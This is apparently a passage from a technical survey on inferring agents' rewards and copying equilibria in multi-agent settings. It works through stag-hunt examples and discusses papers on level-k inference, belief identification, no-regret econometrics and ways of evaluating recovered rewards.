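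$$P(k\mid \text{steps }1,\dots,t)\;\propto\;\pi_i^{k}(a_{i,t}\mid s_t)\;P(k\mid \text{steps }1,\dots,t-1).$$

If a hunter in the stag hunt is initially equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2, and then chooses stag once in three rounds, level 1 becomes about 66 times as likely as level 2, given the true reward. The probabilities are then 98.5% for level 1 and 1.5% for level 2.

The algorithm then alternates between levels and rewards:

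1. Compute every agent's policy at every level under the current rewards, and how each policy would change if the rewards changed.
2. For each recorded encounter, compute the probability of each level for each agent.
3. Average the log-likelihood of the encounter over the levels, using these probabilities as weights.
4. Move the reward parameters in the direction that raises this average, and repeat.

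The policies are simple to differentiate because the derivative at one level depends only on the derivatives at the level below. Tian and colleagues replace the maximum in the value formula with a smooth approximation to make it differentiable.

They describe the average in step 3 as an approximation to the likelihood of the data. A short calculation shows that, with equal starting probabilities, the average equals the true log-likelihood minus the entropy of the level probabilities, plus a constant. The method therefore slightly favors rewards under which the agents' levels are easy to tell apart, whether or not they are in reality.

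More basically, different combinations of levels and rewards can produce the same behavior. Suppose the hunters within each of two populations have the same gains. In the first population, $x=1$ and $y=-2$, so level-1 hunters choose stag 11.9% of the time and level-2 hunters 0.14%. In the second, $x=-2.79$ and $y=-0.50$, so hare is always better, and the two percentages are swapped between levels. If an observer starts with equal probabilities for levels 0 to 2, any record of one hunter, however long, fits both rewards equally well. Only the behavior of a level-3 hunter would distinguish the rewards, since that hunter would choose stag 0.03% of the time in the first population and 4.4% in the second.

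If the observer does know the levels, differences between them help it recover the gains. A level-1 hunter with the true gains gives the equation $x+y=-1$, and a level-2 hunter gives $0.119x+0.881y=-1.64$. The two equations together determine both gains because hunters at different levels expect their partners to behave differently. This provides variation that the observer would otherwise have to get from new opponents.

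### Drivers merging onto a motorway

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a Pac-Man maze and a merging task, with 30 encounters each. The learned weights on the reward features correlated strongly with the true ones. As they point out, this mainly checks that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the simulated agents followed the same level-k model that the method assumes. Their level-0 agents pursue immediate reward and treat others as stationary objects, rather than acting at random.

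Tian and colleagues then used recordings of real drivers in a forced merge, with 30 encounters for training and 15 for testing. A car in the lower lane has to enter the upper lane, which another car occupies. Each driver's reward was a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. They compared their method with two alternatives. One assumed that every driver reasons at level 1. The other, a leader-follower method, fixed the drivers' roles in advance and let each respond to the other's recorded trajectory.

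| | Inferred levels | Everyone at level 1 | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from recorded trajectories | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
| Share of yielding decisions predicted correctly | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The shares match 14, 11 and 9 correct predictions out of 15, so the advantage over the level-1 method could be as small as three encounters. Tian and colleagues argue that people rarely play equilibrium strategies, but neither alternative in their driving test assumes an equilibrium, so the test does not compare level-k reasoning with a QRE.

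The three methods also produced different estimates of what the drivers wanted. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced all three features, while the driver with the right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, since drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. When all drivers were assumed to be at level 1, both appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the weights for the driver with the right of way fell into two clusters, depending on where the search started. The drivers' true weights are unknown, so the only evidence for the estimates with inferred levels is that method's better predictions.

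Tian and colleagues also noticed that drivers seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of some encounters in order to dominate the interaction. Their model cannot represent this because it keeps levels fixed.

### Teammates who discover each other's goals

Level-k agents may be wrong about how others think, but in this model they still know what the others want, since a level-2 driver needs the other driver's reward to compute a level-1 response. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) also drops the assumption that agents know each other's rewards. It considers teams of strangers who must work out each other's goals during the task. A theory of mind is an agent's model of what others want, believe and will do. In this paper it is a probability distribution over a short list of candidate reward functions, called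 profiles.

The method works in two phases. The observer first goes through the record and reconstructs what each agent could have concluded about its teammate. After each action $a$ of the teammate, the probability of profile $m$ changes according to Bayes' rule:

$$b'(m)\;\propto\;P(a\mid m)\;b(m).$$

The observer then infers each agent's reward separately with a single-agent maximum-entropy method. This requires simulations in which the teammate acts according to the reconstructed beliefs, which change from step to step.

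In the stag hunt, suppose that a hunter considers two equally likely profiles for the partner, one that hunts stag 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. The hunter expects the partner to hunt stag with probability 0.5 and, at $\lambda=0.25$, chooses stag 11.9% of the time. After seeing the partner hunt stag once, the hunter gives the first profile a probability of 0.8, expects stag with probability 0.68, and chooses stag 54% of the time. The two choice probabilities give the equations $0.5x+0.5y=-0.5$ and $0.68x+0.32y=0.04$, whose only solution is $x=1$ and $y=-2$. Changing beliefs can therefore identify a reward that a settled belief would leave ambiguous, if the observer has the right profiles and starting probabilities.

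The test was a simulated search for victims on a grid. A medic can search, treat victims, wait and call for help, while an explorer can only search, move and help with evacuations. Both must stand in the same place and act together to evacuate a victim. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath gave each agent a known reward and recorded 16 runs of 25 steps. In these runs each agent knew the other's reward, but the inference method did not use this fact. The team tried four assumptions about what an agent believes of its teammate:

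- It knows the teammate's true goals.
- It is certain that the teammate has the opposite goals.
- It updates probabilities over the true goals, the opposite goals and random behaviour.
- It updates probabilities over random behaviour, a purely task-oriented teammate and a purely social one.

The table compares the true reward weights with the inferred ones. The last two rows measure how far the resulting behaviour differs from the demonstrations, by summing the gaps between the average totals of each feature. New runs with the true rewards score 2.38 for the medic and 2.25 for the explorer, so scores near these values are as good as sampling noise allows.

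| | True weight | True goals known | List includes true goals | List excludes true goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuate victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: go to a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuate victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Difference in medic's behaviour | | 4.52 | 7.53 | 4.50 |
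| Difference in explorer's behaviour | | 3.06 | 2.13 | 1.26 |

The behaviour matches fairly well, and no worse when the list of profiles lacks the true goals. The weights don't match. The medic appears to value waiting almost as much as evacuating victims, although the true weight on evacuation is 21 times as large. A medic often has to wait for the explorer before an evacuation, so the two features occur together and are hard to separate in the data. The explorer's weight on answering a call ranges from 0.01 to 0.62 across the three assumptions, so it is hard to say how much this explorer cares about helping.

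When each agent was certain that its teammate had the opposite goals, the weights never converged. A medic who expects the explorer to avoid evacuations cannot plan for one, so no reward reproduced the recorded cooperation. The failure came from a wrong belief that the record could not correct. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath instead attribute it to including the opposite goals among the profiles, but the third assumption also includes them, and there the weights converged because the probability of the opposite goals soon fell close to zero.

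In another test, the demonstrators did not know each other's goals at first and learned them during the task. The behaviour again matched, with differences of 2.55 for the medic and 2.63 for the explorer. The inference used the same kind of belief updating as the demonstrators, so the test does not cover people who update their beliefs too quickly or too slowly. The team says the next step is to use human data.

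### Cautious beliefs and cautious preferences

Suppose that a hunter rarely goes after the stag. The hunter may dislike the risk of returning with nothing, or may think that the partner is unreliable. If $b$ is the hunter's belief that the partner will hunt stag, the observer learns only the average

$$g=b\,x+(1-b)\,y,$$

and $b$ is now unknown as well as $x$ and $y$.

Watching the hunter with more partners solved the problem in an earlier section, but it no longer does, because each new partner adds one equation and one unknown belief. In that section a hunter had an average gain of 0.929 with one partner and $-0.5$ with another. With free beliefs, any $x$ of at least 0.929 and any $y$ of at most $-0.5$ fit both records. For example, a hunter with $x=10$ and $y=-1$ would fit if it expected the partners to hunt stag only 17.5% and 4.5% of the time. The kind of game is also undetermined again,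 since a player of chicken with $x=-1$ and $y=2$ fits with beliefs of 36% and 83%, so this player expects the less reliable partner to be the more reliable one.

Economists face the same problem when they study firms. A chain that stays out of a town may expect low profits there, or may wrongly expect a rival to open a branch. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, separate the two explanations with an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes the rival's behavior but has no direct effect on the firm's own profit. Examples of such variables in Aguirregabiria (2020), *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, include the rival's input prices, its capital stock and whether it is already in the market.

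Suppose a partner's distance from the hare meadow affects how often the partner hunts stag, but does not affect the hunter's own gains. The observer records both players at three distances.

| Partner's home | Partner hunts stag | Hunter's belief | Hunter's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the hares | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Near the hares | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

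The observer sees the second column directly and works out the last from the hunter's choices, but does not see the beliefs. Since $x$ and $y$ are the same in every row, any change in the gain is proportional to the change in the belief. If the beliefs were correct, the gain would change 1.75 times as much from the first row to the third as from the first to the second, because the partner's frequency falls by 0.7 by the third row and by 0.4 by the second. The actual ratio is 1.25, so at least one belief must be wrong. This is the logic of Aguirregabiria and Magesan's first result, that an exclusion restriction makes it possible to test whether beliefs are in equilibrium.

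Their second result is that an observer who knows the beliefs at two values of the excluded variable can recover the beliefs at the other values, and not only reject equilibrium. If the hunter's beliefs in the first two rows are known to be correct, the equations $0.9x+0.1y=0.7$ and $0.5x+0.5y=-0.5$ give $x=1$ and $y=-2$. The belief in the third row is then $b=(g-y)/(x-y)=0.4$.

Knowledge of these two beliefs has to come from outside the record of play, and the test cannot replace it. Consider a hunter whose beliefs are always halfway between the truth and one half, so 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35. The gains are then 0.1, $-0.5$ and $-0.95$. The difference between the first and third gains is 1.75 times the difference between the first and second, the same ratio that correct beliefs would produce. An observer who assumes the hunter's beliefs are correct will infer $x=0.25$ and $y=-1.25$. The inferred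 difference $x-y$, which measures how much the partner's choice matters to the hunter, is half its true value.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan found a bias in the same direction in data on where fast-food chains opened stores in the United Kingdom during the industry's early years. Their excluded variable was the rival's store network in the previous year, which affects the rival's cost of expanding but not the firm's own profit, given the rival's current stores. They assumed that firms have correct beliefs about markets close to the rival's existing network and placed no restrictions on beliefs about more distant markets. They found significant evidence of biased beliefs, and imposing correct beliefs everywhere made competition appear substantially less important to profits.

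The conclusion depends on firms being right about nearby markets, which is a reasonable assumption but one that the store openings cannot confirm. In the working-paper version, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2012) also allow researchers to ask players for their beliefs at a few points, which is feasible in a laboratory. Aguirregabiria leaves beliefs unrestricted and shows that restrictions such as level-k can then be tested.

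### Can simplicity separate a planner from its reward?

Beliefs are only one way an agent may depart from perfect rationality. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers all of them at once. It defines the planner as the rule that turns an agent's reward into a policy. This rule could be perfect optimisation, a logit rule with some $\lambda$, level-2 reasoning, or habit. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ exactly and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

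Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, since the planner can specify what the agent does there too. Building on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that whatever an assistant does on such an agent's behalf, the agent may have a reward under which the assistant's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

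Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Three absurd explanations are always available. For a hunter who always hunts hare, they are:

- The hunter wants nothing and hunts hare by habit.
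- The hunter takes whatever action gives the most immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for hunting hare and 0 for anything else.
- The hunter always takes the worst action available, and hunting hare is punished.

Any correct explanation contains a planner and a reward that together produce the policy, so a short program can compute the policy from them and rearrange it into one of the absurd explanations. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation of any kind. A short program can also turn any explanation $(p,R)$ into one with the reward $-R$ and a planner that minimises where $p$ maximises. This adds only the complexity of two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to avoid.

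Armstrong and Mindermann prove these statements for programming languages in which such rearrangements are short. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and judgments about that differ between cultures and within one person over time. The claim about $-R$ does not depend on this argument.

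They also answer several proposals for keeping simplicity as the criterion. One could count running time as well as program length, since the second explanation seems to require needless computation to check every action. But a planner that recognises this kind of reward can skip the check, so the penalty disappears. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the hunter who wants nothing, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but one can still build absurd explanations that apply one trick in some states and another in the rest.

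Even when the explanations all predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is right as soon as someone acts on the answer. A partner who wants to please the hunter should bring a hare under one explanation and never bring one under another. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with two physical theories that make identical predictions, where it makes no practical difference which one we use.

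The result only rules out inference without assumptions about the planner. The logit rule, for example, excludes $-R$ because a positive $\lambda$ makes better actions more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation can establish them. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, since people's errors are systematic, and simplicity too weak. They hope that a small set of assumptions between the two will be enough. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

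Their poker example shows that different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same action. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident betting that he will. The two rewards are opposites, but her call fits both. An observer could tell these explanations apart by looking at how Alice decides, if her procedure includes an estimate of Bob's hand based on the cards alone. But the observer would have to know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is difficult for a human brain. In practice, one would watch Alice when she knows what Bob holds, which fixes her belief, as the two known beliefs do in Aguirregabiria and Magesan's method.

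### Players who are still learning

Beliefs are often wrong because players are still learning. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer players' values during this period without modelling their beliefs at all. They assume only that the learning works reasonably well. Over $T$ rounds, a player's average payoff must come within $\varepsilon$ of what the best single action, repeated in every round, would have earned against the same opponents:

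$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_i(a_{i,t},a_{-i,t})\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_i(a',a_{-i,t})-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every action }a'.$$

Many learning algorithms guarantee this with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks over time. In a two-action game such as the stag hunt, the condition is the same as the one for a correlated equilibrium, with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. Suppose that in 100 rounds both hunters chose stag 60 times and hare 20 times, and that each was alone in choosing stag 10 times. With $\varepsilon=0$, a hunter's gains must satisfy

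$$0.1x+0.2y\le 0,\qquad 0.6x+0.1y\ge 0.$$

These inequalities imply that $x\ge0$ and that $y$ lies between $-6x$ and $-x/2$. So the hunter wants to match the partner, and prefers stag once the partner's probability of hunting stag exceeds a threshold somewhere between 1/3 and 6/7. If both hunters had hunted stag from the start, we could have inferred only that $x\ge0$.

Nekipelov and colleagues apply the idea to the auctions that sell advertising next to search results. An advertiser bids an amount per click, higher bids win better positions, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the position. The only unknown is $v$, the value of a click to the advertiser. For each alternative bid, let $\Delta P$ be the change in clicks it would have brought and $\Delta C$ the change in cost. The condition becomes

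$$v\,\Delta P\;\le\;\Delta C+\varepsilon .$$

Higher bids put an upper limit on $v$ and lower bids a lower limit. If a higher bid would have brought 20 more clicks a day for an extra \$40, a click is worth at most \$2 to an advertiser without regret. If a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved \$30, a click is worth at least \$1.50. Allowing a regret of \$10 a day widens the range to between \$1 and \$2.50. The set of all pairs $(v,\varepsilon)$ that fit the data is convex, and the estimate of this set converges almost as fast as estimates that assume an equilibrium.

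They tested the method on a week of data from Bing, using nine advertisers who changed their bids up to several times an hour and so probably used software. For each advertisement, they picked the value per click that required the least regret relative to the advertiser's payoff. About 30% of the advertisements required almost no regret. For the others, the required regret was spread evenly between zero and 40%, which suggests that the bidding software was still learning. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value on average. They had no independent measure of the true values to check these estimates against, and the method assumes that a click's value stays the same all week.

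The inference relies heavily on the auction's rules because they reduce each player's payoffs to one unknown number. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that the set of values consistent with small regret can have an arbitrary shape for games in general.

A no-regret condition limits how badly players do but does not depend on the order in which they acted. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) instead models how bidders learn and uses that model to derive equations for estimating their values. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) takes a similar approach to games in which the payoff rule is completely unknown, as with a platform's secret formula for bonuses and penalties. It represents this rule, called the mechanism, with a neural network that maps the joint action to a payoff for every agent.

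In their model, each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, the agent moves every score towards the payoff that the action would have earned against what the others just did:

$$Q_{i,t+1}(a_i)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{i,t}(a_i)+\alpha\,R_i(a_i,a_{-i,t}).$$

The agent then chooses an action by the logit rule, with a small probability of picking at random. For any candidate mechanism, the observer can compute these scores round by round, and from them the probability of every recorded action. DIML differentiates through the whole learning process to adjust the network so that the recorded actions are as likely as possible.

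The order of events gives an observer information that an equilibrium does not. Suppose a hunter starts with equal scores, $\alpha=0.5$, and the partner hunts stag in the first round and hare in the second. The difference between the hunter's scores is $0.5x$ after the first round and $0.25x+0.5y$ after the second. With the true gains, these are 0.5 and $-0.75$, so at $\lambda=0.25$ the hunter chooses stag with probability 0.88 in the second round and 0.05 in the third. An observer who saw enough hunters go through this sequence could solve for both gains.

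Solving for the gains requires knowing how the hunters learn. An observer who assumed that hunters respond only to the last round ($\alpha=1$) would infer $x=0.5$ and $y=-0.75$ from the same data. With these gains, a hunter would join a stag hunt if the partner were more than 60% likely to join, but the true threshold is 67%.

An and Du prove that when agents respond noisily to the others' observed actions, the record determines the difference in payoff between any two of an agent's actions, for each combination of the others' actions. The payoffs themselves are known only up to an added amount that depends only on the others' actions, as in the stag hunt, and if $\lambda$ is unknown, their scale is unknown too. They prove this for a simplified model without the running scores, and their convergence result assumes independent observations, although successive rounds of learning are not independent.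 They rely on simulations for the full model.

The simulations covered random payoff rules for four agents with five actions each, congestion charges and public-goods subsidies for three agents, and anonymous games with 40 to 300 agents. DIML recovered the payoff differences in all of them. In the games with random payoff rules, it did better than a table with a separate entry for each of the 625 joint actions. In the congestion and subsidy games, a model that knew the form of the payoff rule did better than DIML. When DIML assumed the wrong learning settings, such as the wrong temperature, it made poor predictions of how agents would behave with different learning parameters in every game where the team tested this. The team did not test agents that learn by a different kind of rule, such as real users of a platform, who may see only the payoff of the action they took.

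An and Du criticise reward inference for confusing agents' preferences with incentives set by others. But their method makes the reverse mistake of attributing everything that drives behaviour to the mechanism. If one driver avoids a toll road and another doesn't, the network can fit this behaviour with a higher toll for the first driver, even if both pay the same and the first has less money to spare. An auditor who wants to know whether a platform treats its users equally would need some payoffs measured in money to tell these cases apart.

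## Testing whether a recovered reward is right

An earlier section showed that when two hunters each choose stag in 97.6% of rounds at $\lambda=0.25$, the false gains $x=0.95$ and $y=0$ fit their choices as well as the true gains $x=1$ and $y=-2$. Researchers have several tests that might catch such a mistake, but the false gains pass some of them and score better than the true gains on one.

### Held-out actions

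The simplest test is to set aside part of the record and check how well the recovered reward predicts it. The usual score is the log-loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the actions the agent took, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each, so lower is better. If the held-out rounds come from the same pair of hunters, both rewards score 0.112, because the true gains predict stag in 97.62% of rounds and the false ones in 97.61%. This test can show that a method has overfitted its sample, but it cannot distinguish between rewards in the feasible set, which all predict the same behaviour in the situation that produced the record.

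The two rewards come apart when the hunter meets a different partner.

| Partner hunts stag | Hunter's actual chance of stag | Chance predicted from $x=0.95$, $y=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 90% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 87.0% |
| 0% | 0.03% | 50.0% |

With the half-and-half partner, the false reward has a log-loss of 1.81 and the true reward has 0.37, while guessing 50% every time would give 0.69. Three rounds with this partner are enough, on average, to make the true reward about 77 times as likely as the false one. The partner who hunts stag 90% of the time is a much weaker test, because the two rewards' predictions differ by less than three percentage points.

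### Comparison with a known reward

In a simulation, the researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can compare it with the recovered one. They usually do this with Pearson's correlation, which compares the values, or Spearman's, which compares their rank order. Neither accounts for which differences affect behaviour. The table shows three rewards for a hunter and their Pearson correlation with the true one.

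| | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare while partner hunts stag | Both hunt hare | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A reward with $x=0.95$, $y=0$ | 3.95 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| True reward, minus 4 if the partner hunts stag | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −0.19 |

The third reward leads to the same choices as the true one, whoever the partner is, yet its correlation is negative. The second has a correlation of 0.88, even though it makes a hunter far too willing to chase stags. A fairer test would compare only what behaviour can reveal, which here is $x$ and $y$. With several states, it would also have to ignore potential shaping. A raw correlation is more informative when the form of the reward rules out most of these changes that don't affect behaviour, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, where the reward depends only on the state.

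### Returns and the Nash gap

Another test trains new agents on the recovered reward and compares their true return with that of the demonstrators. Suppose two new hunters start by choosing at random and then repeatedly respond to each other. With the false gains, they settle on hunting stag 97.6% of the time and earn 3.88 per round, just as the demonstrators did. With the true gains, they settle on hares and earn 2.00. The wrong reward does better on this test because the true game has three quantal response equilibria at this temperature, while the false one has only the equilibrium in the record. A poor return can mean that the reward is wrong or that the new agents reached a different equilibrium.

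The Nash gap in the true game is small in both cases. The hunters who mostly hunt stag could each gain 0.02 by deviating, and the hare hunters could each gain less than 0.001. The gap therefore shows whether the new behaviour is stable under the true rewards, but not whether it resembles the demonstrations or whether the recovered reward is right for other partners.

Whether a mistake matters also depends on how the reward is used. Bergerault and colleagues consider the Nash gap suitable when the other players will not adapt. For a leader whose follower will adapt, they measure how much the leader loses by planning with the recovered reward. Suppose a partner earns 1 whenever the hunter hunts stag and loses 0.6 whenever the partner does. A partner planning with the false gains would hunt stag 37% of the time, expecting the hunter to join in 80% of the time, for a profit of 0.58 per round.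 The hunter would actually join in only 3% of the time, and the partner would lose 0.19 per round. The best plan is to hunt stag 91% of the time, which earns 0.40 per round. Without the 0.6 loss, the partner's best plan would be to always hunt stag under either reward, so the mistake would do no harm.

### Why matching returns says little about deviations

Many methods aim to reproduce the experts' returns. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is much easier than reproducing the experts' resistance to deviations. In its setting, a mediator, such as a route-planning app, learns from an expert mediator which actions to recommend to a group of agents. The value gap is the largest drop in any agent's return when everyone follows the learner's recommendations instead of the expert's.

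An agent's return depends only on how often the group takes each joint action in each state and on the reward for doing so. A learner that reproduces these frequencies therefore reproduces everyone's return, whatever the rewards are. Small errors are manageable too, because the mediator can treat the group as a single agent. If the learner's recommendations differ from the expert's by $\varepsilon$ on average over $H$ steps, simple copying has a value gap of order $\varepsilon H^2$ at most, since one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow. Inverse reinforcement learning lets the learner practise in the environment, which reduces the bound to order $\varepsilon H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error in matching the expert's average rewards per step.

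Drivers may ignore the app, however. The regret of a mediator is the most that any one agent could gain by disobeying while the others obey, and the regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. Write $J_i(\sigma)$ for agent $i$'s return under mediator $\sigma$, $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ for its return when it deviates according to a rule $\phi$, and $\sigma_E$ for the expert. The gain from deviating splits into three parts:

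$$J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma)=\underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)}_{\text{learner vs expert after the deviation}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain from disobeying the expert}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{value gap}} .$$

Matching returns makes the last part zero, and the middle part is at most the expert's regret. The demonstrations don't bound the first part, because a deviation can take the group to states the expert never visited. With only one agent, no one else's behaviour in those states matters, and the two gaps are equal.

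Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the regret gap is almost as large as possible. Two agents share the same reward and have three actions each. The expert tells both to play $a_1$ at the start, which leads to a path with no reward. If agent 1 plays $a_2$ instead, the pair reaches a state that it never visits when both agents follow the expert. There the expert recommends $a_3$ to both, and agent 1 gains nothing by deviating again. The learner has no data on this state and recommends $a_1$ to both. If agent 1 then plays $a_2$, the pair enters a path that gives a reward of 1 per step. The learner and the expert produce the same behavior as long as both agents follow their recommendations, but the expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is $H-2$, or 8 in a game of ten steps.

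In this example the agents share the reward, so the deviation benefits both of them, and the learner's advice is unstable but not harmful. When the agents' interests conflict, the same lack of data lets one agent exploit another.

Inverse reinforcement learning does not fix this. By practicing, the learner can find out where a deviation leads, but not what the expert would have done there. Let $\beta$ be the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any state, and $u$ a bound on the most the expert can lose from a single action. For both copying and inverse reinforcement learning, the regret gap can be as large as order $\varepsilon uH/\beta$, and $1/\beta$ can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Tang and colleagues remove $1/\beta$ in two ways. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that a deviating agent would visit more often. This works only if the expert visits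 every state. BLADES lets agents deviate and asks the expert what it would recommend in the states they reach. Both methods consider every possible deviation, and that number grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Which kinds of exact match are enough

Matching the demonstrations perfectly guarantees an equilibrium only under certain conditions. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that the guarantee holds if the experts visit every state and the learner reproduces the frequency of every joint action in every state, because the learner's policy is then the same as the experts'.

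Agents can visit each state as often as the experts do without playing an equilibrium, even if the experts visit every state. In the paper's example, two agents with a shared reward move among three states. Both experts always play $a_1$ and spend a third of their time in each state. If agent 2 always plays $a_2$ instead, the pair still spends a third of its time in each state, but moves between the states in a way that gives the worst reward at every step. Agent 2 could gain at least $\tfrac{5}{3}/(1-\gamma)$ by switching back to $a_1$, which is 16.7 at $\gamma=0.9$. A test that compares only the recorded and simulated positions of animals or cars could miss such an error.

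The situation is better when each agent's policy is best whatever the others do, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. If the copy of each of $n$ agents' policies is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average in the states the experts visit, adding up the errors over actions, the Nash gap is at most

$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two agents, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 4, while the largest possible gap is 20 for rewards between $-1$ and 1. In other games, a small error in one agent's copied policy can completely change another agent's best response, and the bound has to include the size of that change. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr show that working out how small the Nash gap could be for a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a known game with two players and a single round.

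### The cost of missing coverage

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, show how much data copying needs in two-player zero-sum games. They compare how often each state occurs in the demonstrations with how often it would occur if one player kept to the expert policy and the other played a best response to the copied one. The largest ratio for each player, added together, gives a coefficient $C$. With $N$ recorded games, $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per player, the Nash gap of the copied policies is at most

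$$C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SA\log^2(2S/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Their Nash gap adds up the two players' possible gains.) If $C$ doubles, the same guarantee takes four times as much data.

Noisy experts visit every state that some sequence of actions can reach, which Freihaut and Ramponi count as an advantage of observing a quantal response equilibrium. But a player who deviates can still reach some states much more often than the experts do, which makes the ratio large. Our two hunters both choose hare in only one round in about 1,800. If that joint choice led to a separate state, and one hunter always chose hare, the pair would reach that state once in 42 rounds, or 42 times as often.

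If the ratio is infinite because the expert never visits a state that a best response can reach, copying can fail completely. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from a fixed record, there is a zero-sum game where the Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the record is and even if the learner knows the transition probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner with that knowledge could steer back to states the expert visited, but in the zero-sum game, every pair of actions in the critical state leads to a different state, so the learner cannot tell which of its own actions are safe.

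A learner who can ask the expert questions avoids the problem, but may need to ask many. MAIL-BRO repeatedly finds a best response to the current copy, plays the two against each other, asks the expert what it would do in a state that comes up, and adjusts the copy. The number of questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Nash gap the learner will accept, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many. MURMAIL does not need a way to compute best responses. It trains an opponent to seek out states where the copy and the expert disagree, but the number of questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many. In an experiment, MURMAIL still learned when the coefficient was infinite and copying failed, but copying could be more efficient when the coefficient was finite.

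A follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), makes the coverage condition stricter and reduces the number of questions a learner must ask the expert. It describes a game with three states in which player 2 chooses between a safe state worth 0 and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that is worth 1 to player 1. Player 2 loses by going there against an expert, so no best response to the expert leads there and the demonstrations never show it. But a learner that has seen no play in that state doesn't know how to mix its actions, and player 2 can go there and exploit it. The data therefore has to cover the states that a best response to any policy could reach, not only those that a best response to the expert's policy could reach. For learners that can ask questions, the paper's algorithm MAIL-WARM first learns how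 to reach every state while one player follows the expert, then collects the expert's answers there. This reduces the number of questions to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate.

These results concern copied policies, but they also show that a reward would have to add guidance for states the experts never visited. The true reward would let an observer compute good play there. A recovered reward can also be used to compute play there, but the result comes from the features or the selection rule, because the record contains nothing about those states.

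### Moving the reward to a new environment

Freihaut and Ramponi use the grid-world experiment described earlier as evidence that learning rewards is worth the extra effort. The copied policy recorded only moves, so it kept repeating one that the new obstacle blocked. The learned reward indicated the agents' goals, so planning with it in the new grid could find another route. Copying did better at first in the original grid, probably because the reward method also had to estimate the transition probabilities.

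This change of environment did not alter the agents' goals, and the old record contains good evidence about those goals, so it was an easier test than one that changes how each agent's reward depends on the other's actions. Changing a payoff in the stag hunt can provide the harder test. Suppose that every hare now earns a bonus of 0.5. If the partner still hunts stag 97.6% of the time, the true and the false gains both predict that the hunter will do so 84.7% of the time. If the partner also responds to the bonus, the false gains predict that both will end up hunting stag 29% of the time. In fact they will almost never hunt stag, because each one's doubts about the other reinforce the effect of the bonus. A test in which only one agent adapts would miss the error in the false gains.

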